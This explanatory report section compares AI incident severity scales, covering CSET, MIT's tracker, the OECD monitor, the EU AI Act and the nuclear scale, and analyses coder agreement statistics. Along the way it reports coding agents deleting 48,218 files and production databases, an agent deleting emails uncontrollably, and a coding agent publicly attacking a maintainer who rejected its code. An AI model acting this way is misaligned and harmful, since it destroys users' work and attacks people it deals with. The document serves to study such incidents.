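| 1 May 2024 | "Maybe a third" of Americans | The chief executive's estimate, given to Congress |
| 19 July 2024 | 500 | The first official filing |
| 22 October 2024 | 100 million | The number of notices sent to individuals |
| January 2025 | 190 million | An estimate of people affected |
| 31 July 2025 | 192.7 million | A further estimate, which the company later called final |

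The 500 was a placeholder, not a forecast or a measurement. The US Department of Health and Human Services explains that 500 is the smallest number that puts a breach on its public list, and that Change was still working out the real one. CRN's *Change Healthcare Breach Affected 100M People* reports that UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, had spoken of a third of all Americans eleven weeks earlier, which would be about 110 million people. A forecast that made efficient use of the available information would have started from that figure.

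HHS also checks each filing with the company before posting it, and says this verifies the report's accuracy. The figure of 500 passed that check. An official entry can therefore accurately record what a company filed and still be useless as a measure of harm.

October's figure counted yet another thing, the notices Change had sent. DataBreaches (2024), a site that tracks such incidents, quotes the regulator as saying that Change had sent "approximately 100 million individual notices". In headlines, this became 100 million people affected. DataBreaches asked Change whether the number was an interim update or the total, and got no reply. Three months later the estimate was 190 million, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Nixon Peabody (2025), a law firm, says it rose to 192.7 million at the end of July. A spokesperson confirmed that total as final in Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare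 data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

Every change to the official count was upward. A string of revisions in the same direction is a sign that the forecasts were inefficient, since anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted the next revision. Mankiw and Shapiro mention that the economist William Nordhaus found this pattern in many kinds of forecasts, from nuclear generating capacity to the wider economy.

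Readers should check how a figure was produced before adjusting it. When a company counts people by working through its files, such as customers whose data an agent exposed, the early count is usually a lower limit because each file can add names. A claim that data is irrecoverable may instead overstate the loss, because further searches can only find more of the data. Change Healthcare's first filing of 500 people was also a minimum, so there was no good reason to adjust it downward. The later increase to 192.7 million doesn't show how large revisions usually are, because the 500 was a placeholder and the case is the largest on record.

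### How far corrections travel

A correction helps only the people who see it, and the original version can circulate for a long time. Stories about PocketOS and the Swedish television season kept appearing without the later findings. These examples show that errors persist, but not how many readers believe them. To measure that, a researcher would have to track how many readers of the first story later opened the correction, or ask them months afterwards what they thought had happened. Comparing total page views is not enough, because the correction may have reached different people.

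Official pages can be out of date too. HHS updated its questions and answers about Change Healthcare on 14 March 2025, about seven weeks after UnitedHealth raised its estimate of the number of people affected to 190 million. In its answer about the company's breach report, HHS still gave the number as 500 and wrote that Change was "still determining" the total.

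## What do severity scales measure, and how do they differ?

A severity scale sorts incidents into levels by how bad they were. The levels let people compare incidents whose harms have no common unit, such as an outage and a leak of medical records. They can also determine who responds to an incident, or whether a company must tell a regulator. The scales used for AI and software incidents can rate the same event very differently, largely because they measure different things.

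### Choices behind a scale

A near miss, such as a delete command that a hospital's patient database rejects, ranks at the bottom of a scale of actual harm and near the top of a scale of potential harm. The high rating helps engineers decide what to fix, but it does not belong in an estimate of total harm.

The designer of a scale also chooses between one overall number and a profile, which has a separate rating for each kind of harm. A single number makes it easy to rank incidents, but someone has to decide how much financial loss is as bad as a broken arm, and readers cannot see that decision in the result. A profile avoids that decision but doesn't produce a ranking.

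A loss can be large in absolute terms or large for the victim. DORA, the EU law on computer failures at financial firms, uses both measures. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that an incident can meet DORA's thresholds by affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients. A firm with 2,000 clients passes the 10% threshold when 201 of them lose access, while a firm with 10 million clients passes the 100,000-client threshold when about 1% of them do.

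Finally, the rating can measure the damage before or after recovery. On the first night of the DataTalks.Club incident, the damage would have been rated as the loss of two and a half years of course records, but two days later as a day's outage.

### From the CSET framework to the MIT tracker

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, designed one of the first severity ratings for AI incidents in 2021. Its annotators gave each incident one overall rating. AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* defines the five levels:

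- **Negligible:** minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy.
- **Minor:** limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties.
- **Moderate:** injuries, or a material effect on financial, property or other interests.
- **Severe:** a few people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption across a region or country.
- **Critical:** many deaths, or serious disruption across a country or the world.

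The definitions from "minor" upwards also cover harm that nearly occurred, so a rejected delete command could get the same rating as a completed one. A separate field records whether the harm happened. Annotators marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. For the 44 unclear incidents, a reader cannot tell whether the severity rating describes harm that happened.

CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023, second edition) distinguishes a harm event, which definitely occurred, from a harm issue, which had a reasonable probability of occurring but did not. It leaves severity to future versions of the framework.

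The best-known numerical scale based on CSET's categories was developed outside CSET. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model reads the reports of an incident and lists the harms. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused mistakes. The tool became MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which at first rated ten kinds of harm from 1 to 5. The current version has 13 categories, after adding psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

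MIT FutureTech, a research group, published detailed thresholds for the ten original categories when it asked experts to forecast harm from AI. The tracker's own wording may differ. Three of the ten categories look like this in MIT FutureTech's version:

| Level | Direct financial loss | Physical harm | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | None, or minor injuries | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
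| 2 Minor | $10,000–$1 million | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million–$100 million | 1–99 deaths | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | $100 million–$10 billion | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion or more | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | A total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

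The bands have to be wide to cover everything from a small bill to a global collapse, so most coding-agent incidents will fall in the bottom two. The earlier estimate for DataTalks.Club was $22,000 to $360,000 while the records seemed lost, which is entirely within level 2. After the restore it was $300 to $28,000, which could be level 1 or level 2, so the rating may not change even though the upper estimate fell by more than 90%. The table also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which is probably an oversight.

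Amazon's $1.8 million overrun, if it counts as incident damage, is level 3 for financial loss, the same level that an accident killing 99 people gets for physical harm. Mylius says the levels are not meant to be equivalent across categories. But MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds of harm were possible, and that instruction only works if the levels are roughly comparable.

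Averages of these ratings are also misleading. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses an export of the tracker's data, treats the ratings as ordinal, meaning that they rank incidents but don't measure how far apart they are. For example, incidents that cost $5,000 and $50 million would be rated 1 and 3. Their average rating is 2, the level for losses of up to $1 million, but their average loss is about $25 million.

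The same export has three ratings for each category (direct, indirect and inferred harm), or 30 per incident. An analyst who used only the direct ratings might leave out people such as the car rental firms' customers in the PocketOS incident. The ratings also don't specify who was harmed, as *AI Harmonics* (2025) points out. A $9,000 loss is therefore negligible on this scale even if it closes a small shop.

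MIT's "negligible" level for a type of harm includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a company never discloses what an outage cost, the outage can get the same rating as one that cost nothing.

### The OECD monitor's labels

The OECD's incident monitor has a field called "Severity", but its entries are event types. Perset and Aranda define five types: hazards, serious hazards, incidents, serious incidents and disasters. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society.

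The OECD's severity field doesn't record most of the differences between real incidents. *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (OECD, 2026) covers both an agent that deleted emails uncontrollably and malicious add-ons that stole information from many users. The severity of the whole entry is "AI incident", and it would be the same if the agent had only deleted one person's emails.

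The language model that assigns the labels sometimes records possible harm as actual harm. In February 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in Claude Code that could let an attacker run programs on a developer's computer. The summary in the OECD's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code Expose Developers to Remote Code Execution* (2026) says exploiting them "could compromise" machines. The explanation below it says the flaws "directly led to realized harms" and cites as evidence that researchers demonstrated an attack. Kumar and colleagues would call this a demonstrated capability.

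The mix of press coverage can change the label too. The model classifies each article about an event separately, and the event gets the most common label. In an OECD example, an event first labeled an incident is relabeled a hazard because two of its three articles describe a hazard.

### Severity levels in software operations

Companies that run online services usually assign a severity level while an incident is still going on. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, publishes a scale with three levels. Level 1 is the worst, the reverse of MIT's numbering:

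- **Level 1:** a service is down for all customers, private data has leaked, or customers have lost data.
- **Level 2:** a service is down for some customers, or an important function is badly affected.
- **Level 3:** customers have a minor inconvenience and can work around it, or the service is slow but usable.

The scale doesn't include amounts of money, which makes sense because nobody knows the cost of an incident in its first ten minutes. Any loss of customer data is level 1, however many records are affected. The PocketOS deletion was clearly level 1 on the Saturday, when Crane's customers were missing three months of bookings.

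Engineers also use severity levels to communicate with one another. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean, in the context of incidents* describes engineers who declare a level to get help, even when they can't justify that level. This is sensible during an outage, but it makes a company's past severity levels a poor record of damage, because they partly reflect how worried people were.

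### When other countries should be told

Gomez and colleagues designed a scale for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in sequence, which lead to one of three outcomes: *escalate*, *alert* or *discard*.

An assessor first checks that AI was a cause and that no legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems. Some events are escalated immediately, even if no harm has followed: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or a developer's loss of control of a model. Otherwise, the assessor rates the incident together with any earlier ones that have the same root cause. An incident or group that reaches level 4 out of 5 and spreads across borders is escalated. A near miss that reveals a weakness in other systems leads to an alert, and an incident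 that meets none of these conditions is discarded.

In a trial on ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One alert concerned an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from it. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5. The other alert concerned a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

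The trial also exposed a problem with profiles. A large number of sexual deepfakes scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any under the written thresholds, and the method has no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues still escalated the case after assessing the images as a group, so they must have relied partly on their own judgement instead of the thresholds.

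Almost any single database deletion would end in "discard", which means only that other countries need not act. Grouping related incidents could change that result. If the same agent fault cost 1,000 companies $200,000 each, each loss would be level 2 on MIT FutureTech's bands, but the $200 million total would be level 4.

### Why a vulnerability score is not a harm rating

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents. It builds on CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws, on which EchoLeak scored 9.3. AIVSS adjusts the CVSS score for features of the agent, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use.

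Like EchoLeak's score, an AIVSS score describes what could go wrong, and it may stay the same after someone exploits the flaw. If an agent destroys a company's data by mistake, using permissions it was supposed to have, there may be no vulnerability to score. A security team can use AIVSS to decide what to repair first, but not to estimate what an incident cost.

### Would a deleted database be a "serious incident" in EU law?

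Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act counts an AI system's incident or malfunction as serious if it causes, even indirectly, at least one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

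As far as published accounts show, PocketOS was not a European case, but it is useful for testing the European criteria. Nobody is known to have died or become ill. Car rental software is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible because Railway recovered the data. Even a deletion that shut down a power company would not meet the irreversibility condition if engineers could fully restore its systems.

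The third condition is harder to rule out. EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and requires companies to protect personal data against accidental loss. A company that let an agent delete its only copy of customers' records might have broken that obligation. Gomez and colleagues consider this condition impractical as a trigger, because someone would first have to list every relevant obligation and decide what counts as breaking each one.

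The fourth condition depends on the meaning of "serious" and "property". The definition sets no monetary threshold for "serious", and it leaves open whether data is property, which differs between legal systems. The European Commission's draft guidance offers general principles and examples, according to *Special Considerations* (2026), a white paper from RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software.

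A permanently deleted customer database could therefore meet the definition, but one that the company restores within days probably would not. The duty to report under Article 73 is narrower still, because it applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A coding agent doing routine software work would not normally count as high-risk.

California's SB 53 sets clearer but much higher thresholds. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. None of the database deletions described so far comes close to either threshold.

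### Rating the deletion of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("I broke something"; Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a copy of the project used for testing. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote one that deleted the old copy first.

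The old copy contained 614 *junctions*, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed the links and deleted the real files behind them. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Of these, 7,332 were from the old copy, which leaves the 48,218 that the developer reported.

The script also damaged the project's Git history, which stores earlier versions of the files. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the Reddit post is no longer available.

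SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the incident "catastrophic". On MIT FutureTech's scale, a catastrophic financial loss starts at $100 billion. The table shows how the incident would rate on several scales, based on the developer's report.

| Scale | Likely rating | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, financial loss | 1 or 2 out of 5 | Hours and money needed to rebuild the project |
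| CSET, first edition | Negligible, minor or moderate | Whether the developer recovered the files |
| OECD monitor | AI incident | Whether the harm was "serious", or whether the report was true |
| Atlassian | No level, or level 1 | Whether any customers lost data |
| Gomez and colleagues | Discard | Whether the same fault caused many other losses |

The first rating depends mostly on how long the developer took to rebuild the project. At the $50 to $150 an hour assumed for Grigorev, $10,000 pays for 67 to 200 hours. The loss is level 1 if the rebuild took under 67 hours and level 2 if it took more than 200. Level 3 would require at least 6,700 hours, or more than three years of work for one person. A stricter reading of "direct financial loss" would exclude the developer's unpaid time, which could leave the loss at level 1 however long the work took.

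The number of files lost is little help with any of this, because software projects often contain thousands of files that a developer can download again, such as third-party libraries. This project analysed historical prices of stock options, and some of those may also be available from a supplier. If 47,000 of the 48,218 files were replaceable, the real loss would be the other 1,218, which could still contain months of work.

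The incident would rate "negligible" on CSET's scale if the developer recovered the files quickly, because the harm would have been easy to remedy. Commenters on Reddit suggested file-recovery programs and Windows' shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether either worked. If neither did, the incident could reasonably be rated "minor", which requires limited damage to property, or "moderate", which requires a material effect on somebody's interests.

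The OECD's label would probably be the same in either case. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) classifies the loss of a photographer's whole D drive as clear harm.

The event's possible ratings differ most on Atlassian's scale. The scale is designed for services with customers, but the accounts describe a developer's own working files. SC Media UK refers to "production code" but mentions no customers. If the deleted files included customers' data, the same event would be level 1, the worst on the scale.

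### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

The nuclear industry has more experience with public severity ratings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale in 1990. It has seven levels: 1 to 3 are incidents, and 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

Assessors separately rate the effects on people and the environment, the damage inside the plant, and failures of safety systems. The highest of the three becomes the overall rating, but a safety failure with no actual consequences cannot be rated above 3. This puts near misses and accidents on the same scale without rating a near miss as highly as a disaster. CSET's first edition had no such limit.

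Ratings can also change. After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator gave the first damaged reactor at Fukushima Daiichi a provisional rating of 4. On 18 March it rated three reactors at 5 each. On 12 April it raised the rating to 7, the highest level, using new estimates of the radioactive release and treating the three reactors as a single event. Much of the release had happened in the first weeks, so the increase from 5 to 7 did not mean the accident had suddenly become a hundred times worse.

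Both reasons for the change apply to AI incidents. New evidence can raise the estimated loss, as it did when Hugging Face identified the affected customer datasets. The severity level can also depend on whether investigators count OpenAI's break-ins at several companies as one incident or several.

Fukushima and Chernobyl are the only accidents rated at level 7, the top level, although the regulator put Fukushima's release at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. Comparing the two requires the release estimates as well as the levels. For an agent incident, the equivalent is to report the range of the loss, the hours offline and the number of people affected alongside the rating.

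### Do severity levels waste responders' time?

Dan Slimmon, an engineer who writes about incident response, argued in January 2025 that severity scales waste the time of people handling an incident. While a service is down, they need to know what to do next and whom to call, and choosing between level 1 and level 2 may not help with either.

Honeycomb, a company that sells software for monitoring online services, had published a related argument for sorting incidents by type rather than severity. An urgent security patch may affect no customers yet but need more engineers than a visible outage that one person can fix by restoring the previous version. Customer support needs to know how many users have a problem and how bad it is, while a manager may worry more about an incident that occupies many people for days. The more of these needs a company tries to fit into one scale, the longer people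 argue about which level to assign an incident.

This is a good argument against long discussions during an outage. At midnight, Grigorev needed to know whether AWS had a copy of his missing database, and a severity rating would not have told him. Most teams can decide whom to wake by asking whether customers can use the service, whether data is still disappearing, and who has access to the backups. A company can still use a simple severity level as shorthand for the answers, as long as choosing it takes seconds.

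The argument is much weaker for ratings assigned afterwards. A researcher who rates an incident a month later takes no time from the responders and usually has better evidence about the loss. Without a common scale, it is also hard to tell whether this year's incidents were worse than last year's. The nuclear scale is used this way, to tell the public how serious an event was, and countries' emergency plans do not depend on it.

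The separation can't be complete, because some laws require a company to classify an incident while it is still going on. In that case, the company should mark the first rating as provisional and keep it on record when rating the incident again later.

PocketOS would then have two ratings. Level 1 on Atlassian's scale was the right rating on the Saturday, before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the data. A later rating on MIT's scale would be based on the hours of repair and the rental firms' lost business, and might well be only 1 or 2 out of 5. An analyst who used the Saturday rating as a measure of harm would rank PocketOS with companies that never got their data back.

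## Do different coders rate the same incident alike?

Two people can read the same account of the PocketOS deletion, apply the same scale and still choose different levels. One might treat the rental firms' lost weekend as a small expense, while the other treats it as a substantial loss. Researchers call the people or models that assign such labels *coders*. If coders often disagree, the average severity rating can rise from one year to the next just because different coders did the rating. To find out how often coders disagree, researchers ask at least two of them to rate the same incidents independently and compare their answers.

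### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of incidents that both coders label the same way. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others, because coders who barely read the reports could still agree most of the time by choosing that label.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

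Suppose two invented coders, Ana and Ben, rate 20 coding-agent incidents on a three-level scale:

| | Ben: negligible | Ben: minor | Ben: substantial | Ana's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: negligible | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Ana: minor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ana: substantial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's total | 17 | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Ana and Ben agree on 17 of the 20 incidents, or 85%. But Ana rates 90% of incidents negligible and Ben 85%, so by chance both would choose "negligible" for 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of them. Chance agreement on the other two levels adds 0.75 percentage points, so the total agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 77.25%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.7725) / (1 − 0.7725), or about 0.34.

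The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the coders disagreed on most of the incidents that an estimate of total harm mostly depends on. Four of the 20 incidents were rated above negligible by at least one coder, and the coders agreed on only one of those four. If the 20 incidents had been split about evenly between two levels, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

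The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be much wider in practice. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewed 3,447 cases and agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a prisoner had suffered avoidable harm, but kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 92% agreement, as it would if two reviewers each marked a random 4% or so of cases as harmful. On another 335 cases, the doctors and the study team agreed only 69.0% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.37. The doctors often found harm where the study team found only poor care.

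When one label dominates, a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply even though the coders nearly always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, assumes much less chance agreement in such cases. A researcher could report Ana and Ben's agreement on the same 20 incidents as either 0.34 (kappa) or 0.83 (AC1), so it is best to publish the full table.

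### Ordered levels and missing ratings

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike, but confusing "negligible" with "substantial" is worse than confusing it with "minor". Weighted kappa takes the distance into account. The usual version squares the number of levels between the two ratings:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Ana and Ben disagree on three of the 20 incidents, by one level each, so their average disagreement is 3/20, or 0.15. The average expected by chance is 0.49, so weighted kappa is 1 − 0.15/0.49, or about 0.69.

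That looks much better than 0.34, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the one incident that both coders called substantial. If Ben had called it negligible, raw agreement would have fallen only from 85% to 80%, but weighted kappa would have dropped to −0.09. One rating can determine whether the coders look reliable when a sample has so few serious incidents.

Krippendorff's alpha is useful when some ratings are missing or there are more than two coders. Its formula has the same form:

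α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed within incidents, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were pooled and reassigned at random. Researchers can count all disagreements equally or give larger ones more weight. When all disagreements count equally, alpha for Ana and Ben is 0.35, close to their kappa.

Alpha can still be used when a third coder rates only ten of the incidents, because it compares every pair of ratings that exists. An incident with three ratings supplies three pairs, each weighted less than the single pair from an incident with two ratings. An incident with only one rating is left out. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) uses alpha because its 16 volunteers worked in changing pairs. They rated reports of AI model evaluations, some done by the models' developers and some by outsiders. Alpha was 0.75 for one set of reports and 0.83 for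 the other, and 85.4% of the paired ratings matched exactly.

There is no natural cutoff for acceptable agreement. One common convention calls a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Krippendorff's own convention is stricter. He requires a value above 0.80 for firm conclusions and accepts 0.67 to 0.80 for tentative ones.

### Causes and attackers in AI incident collections

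In the ROGUE-AI collection, two models from different vendors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each gave every incident six labels. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for whether an agent's decision caused the harm and 0.88 for the type of attacker, with the other labels in between. The two models' labels still differed for 134 of the 253 incidents, presumably on at least one of the six. A third model, GPT-5.6-luna, resolved those differences.

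Wang and colleagues then had GPT-5.6-luna label 72 incidents again without seeing the existing labels. All 72 had caused harm outside a test.

| Label | Matches | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was an attacker | 66 of 72 | 92% | about 74% | 0.68 |
| Root cause | 55 of 72 | 76% | about 21% | 0.70 |

After correcting for chance agreement, the attacker and root-cause labels are about equally reliable. Raw agreement is much higher for the attacker label, but 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker, so a coder who always answered "no" would usually have been right. Coders are less likely to agree by chance on the root cause because there are many possible causes.

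Both kappas may be too high because GPT-5.6-luna had also settled the earlier disagreements, so it was partly being compared with itself. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final attacker and root-cause labels in all 30. This result is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 11%. It is also easier to agree with a label you can see than to choose the same one independently.

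Kumar and colleagues publish no agreement figure for the Agent Incident Registry because their second reviewer, who checked all 487 records, could see the first coder's labels. Such a review can catch mistakes, but any agreement rate calculated from it would be too high.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design. It covers 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of 150 before anyone discussed the differences. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it. Kappa was 0.58 for a flag marking cases where the reports could not confirm that the harm had fully happened. The coders therefore had trouble separating confirmed from unconfirmed harm, which any estimate of realized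 harm requires. Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

### How well coders agree on severity

None of those figures covers severity. Mylius's classifier, which became MIT's incident tracker, does rate severity. When Mylius spot-checked it in April 2025, its rating differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, and by much more in some.

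MIT now says the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article. The evidence published so far appears to be a pilot in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports of 10 incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm for each, producing 100 severity ratings. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the EU AI Act.

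The reviewers discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, and MIT compared the labels from eight language models with these. Several models matched the final severity labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other's. The claim is therefore accurate for this sample, but 0.31 is a low standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that best matched the final severity labels, was also the least consistent, giving the same answer in 69% of repeated runs, averaged over all five classifications in the pilot.

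The comparison also slightly favours the models. It compares the reviewers' first answers with each other, but the models' answers with a consensus reached after discussion, which probably contains fewer mistakes and so is easier to match. A fairer test would compare both the models' answers and those of a new group of people with the same consensus.

The low human score may partly have the same cause as Ana and Ben's. Most incidents involve only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so the reviewers probably gave the lowest rating again and again. Ten incidents are also too few to show how reliable the scale is. MIT plans a larger study. The pilot refined the instructions for the EU risk levels on the same incidents it used for testing, so MIT will hold back some human-rated incidents from the larger study.

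*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.89 between two researchers who judged which work tasks were exposed to AI in 100 incidents. A model's kappa with their consensus was 0.76, more than twice the human score in MIT's pilot, but the researchers noted that it missed their own standard. Task exposure is probably easier to judge than severity.

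Experts can also disagree about severity. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the potential harm of AI responses about mental health, and their agreement was no better than chance (alpha = −0.001). Their disagreements were systematic because they worked from different clinical principles.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's severity scores for 100 counselling dialogues with two experts' verdicts of "harmful" or "not harmful". Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, which the paper calls strong alignment, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The comparison also reduced the model's five levels to two, so it could not show whether the model confused level 2 with level 5.

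### Evidence from security flaws and medical errors

Security teams have used CVSS, the scale on which EchoLeak scored 9.3, for much longer than anyone has rated AI incidents. An analyst answers eight questions about a software flaw, and a formula turns the answers into a score. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues gave 196 CVSS users written descriptions of four flaws each.

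Users agreed least on "Scope", which concerns whether an attack can affect anything beyond the flawed component. They split about 60% to 40% on every flaw tested, and one participant compared people's answers to coin tosses. Finn's coefficient, another agreement statistic that runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.1 each time.

The study also shows how much the coefficient depends on the distance between levels. For a flaw in Google Chrome, users split about 70 to 30 between "network" and "local" attack, and the coefficient was 0.33. For another flaw, they split about 60 to 30 between "network" and "adjacent network", and it was 0.75. Users agreed no more about the second flaw, but "network" and "adjacent network" are next to each other on the scale, so the formula counts the disagreement as smaller.

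Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed. If people disagree this often with their own earlier ratings, some disagreement between two coders is ordinary inconsistency.

Hospitals sort medication errors with the NCC MERP index, which has nine categories, from circumstances that could cause an error up to an error that contributes to a death. In *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), 101 users of an error-reporting system classified 27 written scenarios. Kappa was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74.

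Written scenarios give every coder the same clear facts, so agreement on real reports may be lower. The merged scale also no longer separates some of the errors that the original did, so merging two levels is worthwhile only if nobody would act differently on them.

Other medical studies find that raters agree less about severity than about plainer facts. In *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, pharmacists in Chinese hospitals classified problems with patients' medicines, with a kappa of 0.42 for severity and 0.86 for whether the problem had been resolved. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, Korean nurses had a kappa of only 0.21 for the degree of harm and 0.28 for how long it would last.

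### What raises agreement

Coders agree more when they have practised on the same cases. Before the study in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists applied written guidelines to the same patient records and met to discuss every difference. The lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 at the start of data collection and 1.0 a year later. The study had no untrained comparison group, so the training may not fully explain the agreement.

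Wunder and colleagues found that users who consulted the official CVSS documents while rating gave more correct answers, whereas years of experience made no difference. About 30% of users had never read them. But in the NCC MERP study, coders who received a step-by-step decision tool, on paper or on a computer, did no better than those with the index alone. The difficulty may have been in judging the harm, which the tool could not do for them.

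A codebook for coding-agent incidents could include a worked example for each level. The DataTalks.Club incident, as it stood after the restore, would be a good example of the border between the lowest two levels of MIT's financial scale, with a note explaining whether the learners' wasted hours count.

Numeric thresholds also help coders agree. Mylius found more disagreement in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. But coders can still disagree about the estimate they compare with the threshold. Suppose one coder estimates that rebuilding the project with 48,000 deleted files took 60 hours, and another estimates 80. At $150 an hour, their estimates are $9,000 and $12,000, on either side of the $10,000 boundary between levels 1 and 2. If they record their hours as well as their levels, a reader can see that they nearly agree.

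Splitting one judgement into several makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. On the form in the AI Incident Database's *csetv1 annotator 1*, coders record whether tangible harm occurred, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the technology can be clearly linked to the outcome. They must ignore AI involvement when answering the first question. Two people who disagree about whether the Kiro outage was "an AI incident" might give the same answers to the first two questions and differ only on the third.

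The final labels are better when two coders rate every incident and a discussion or a third person settles their differences. This does not raise the agreement score, which researchers must calculate before the discussion, as Jiao and colleagues did. A score calculated afterward only measures whether the coders reached a compromise.

Averaging is another way to use several coders. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* follows a method in which four or five experts independently score an error from 0 to 10. An average below 3 counts as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. The average is steadier than any one score, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

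reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters. When the three mental-health experts rated severity, a single expert's rating had a reliability of 0.19, measured by the intraclass correlation. The average of all three ratings had a reliability of 0.41, as the formula predicts. Reaching 0.80 would take about 18 experts, and even then the average would hide disagreements on principle like those among the three.

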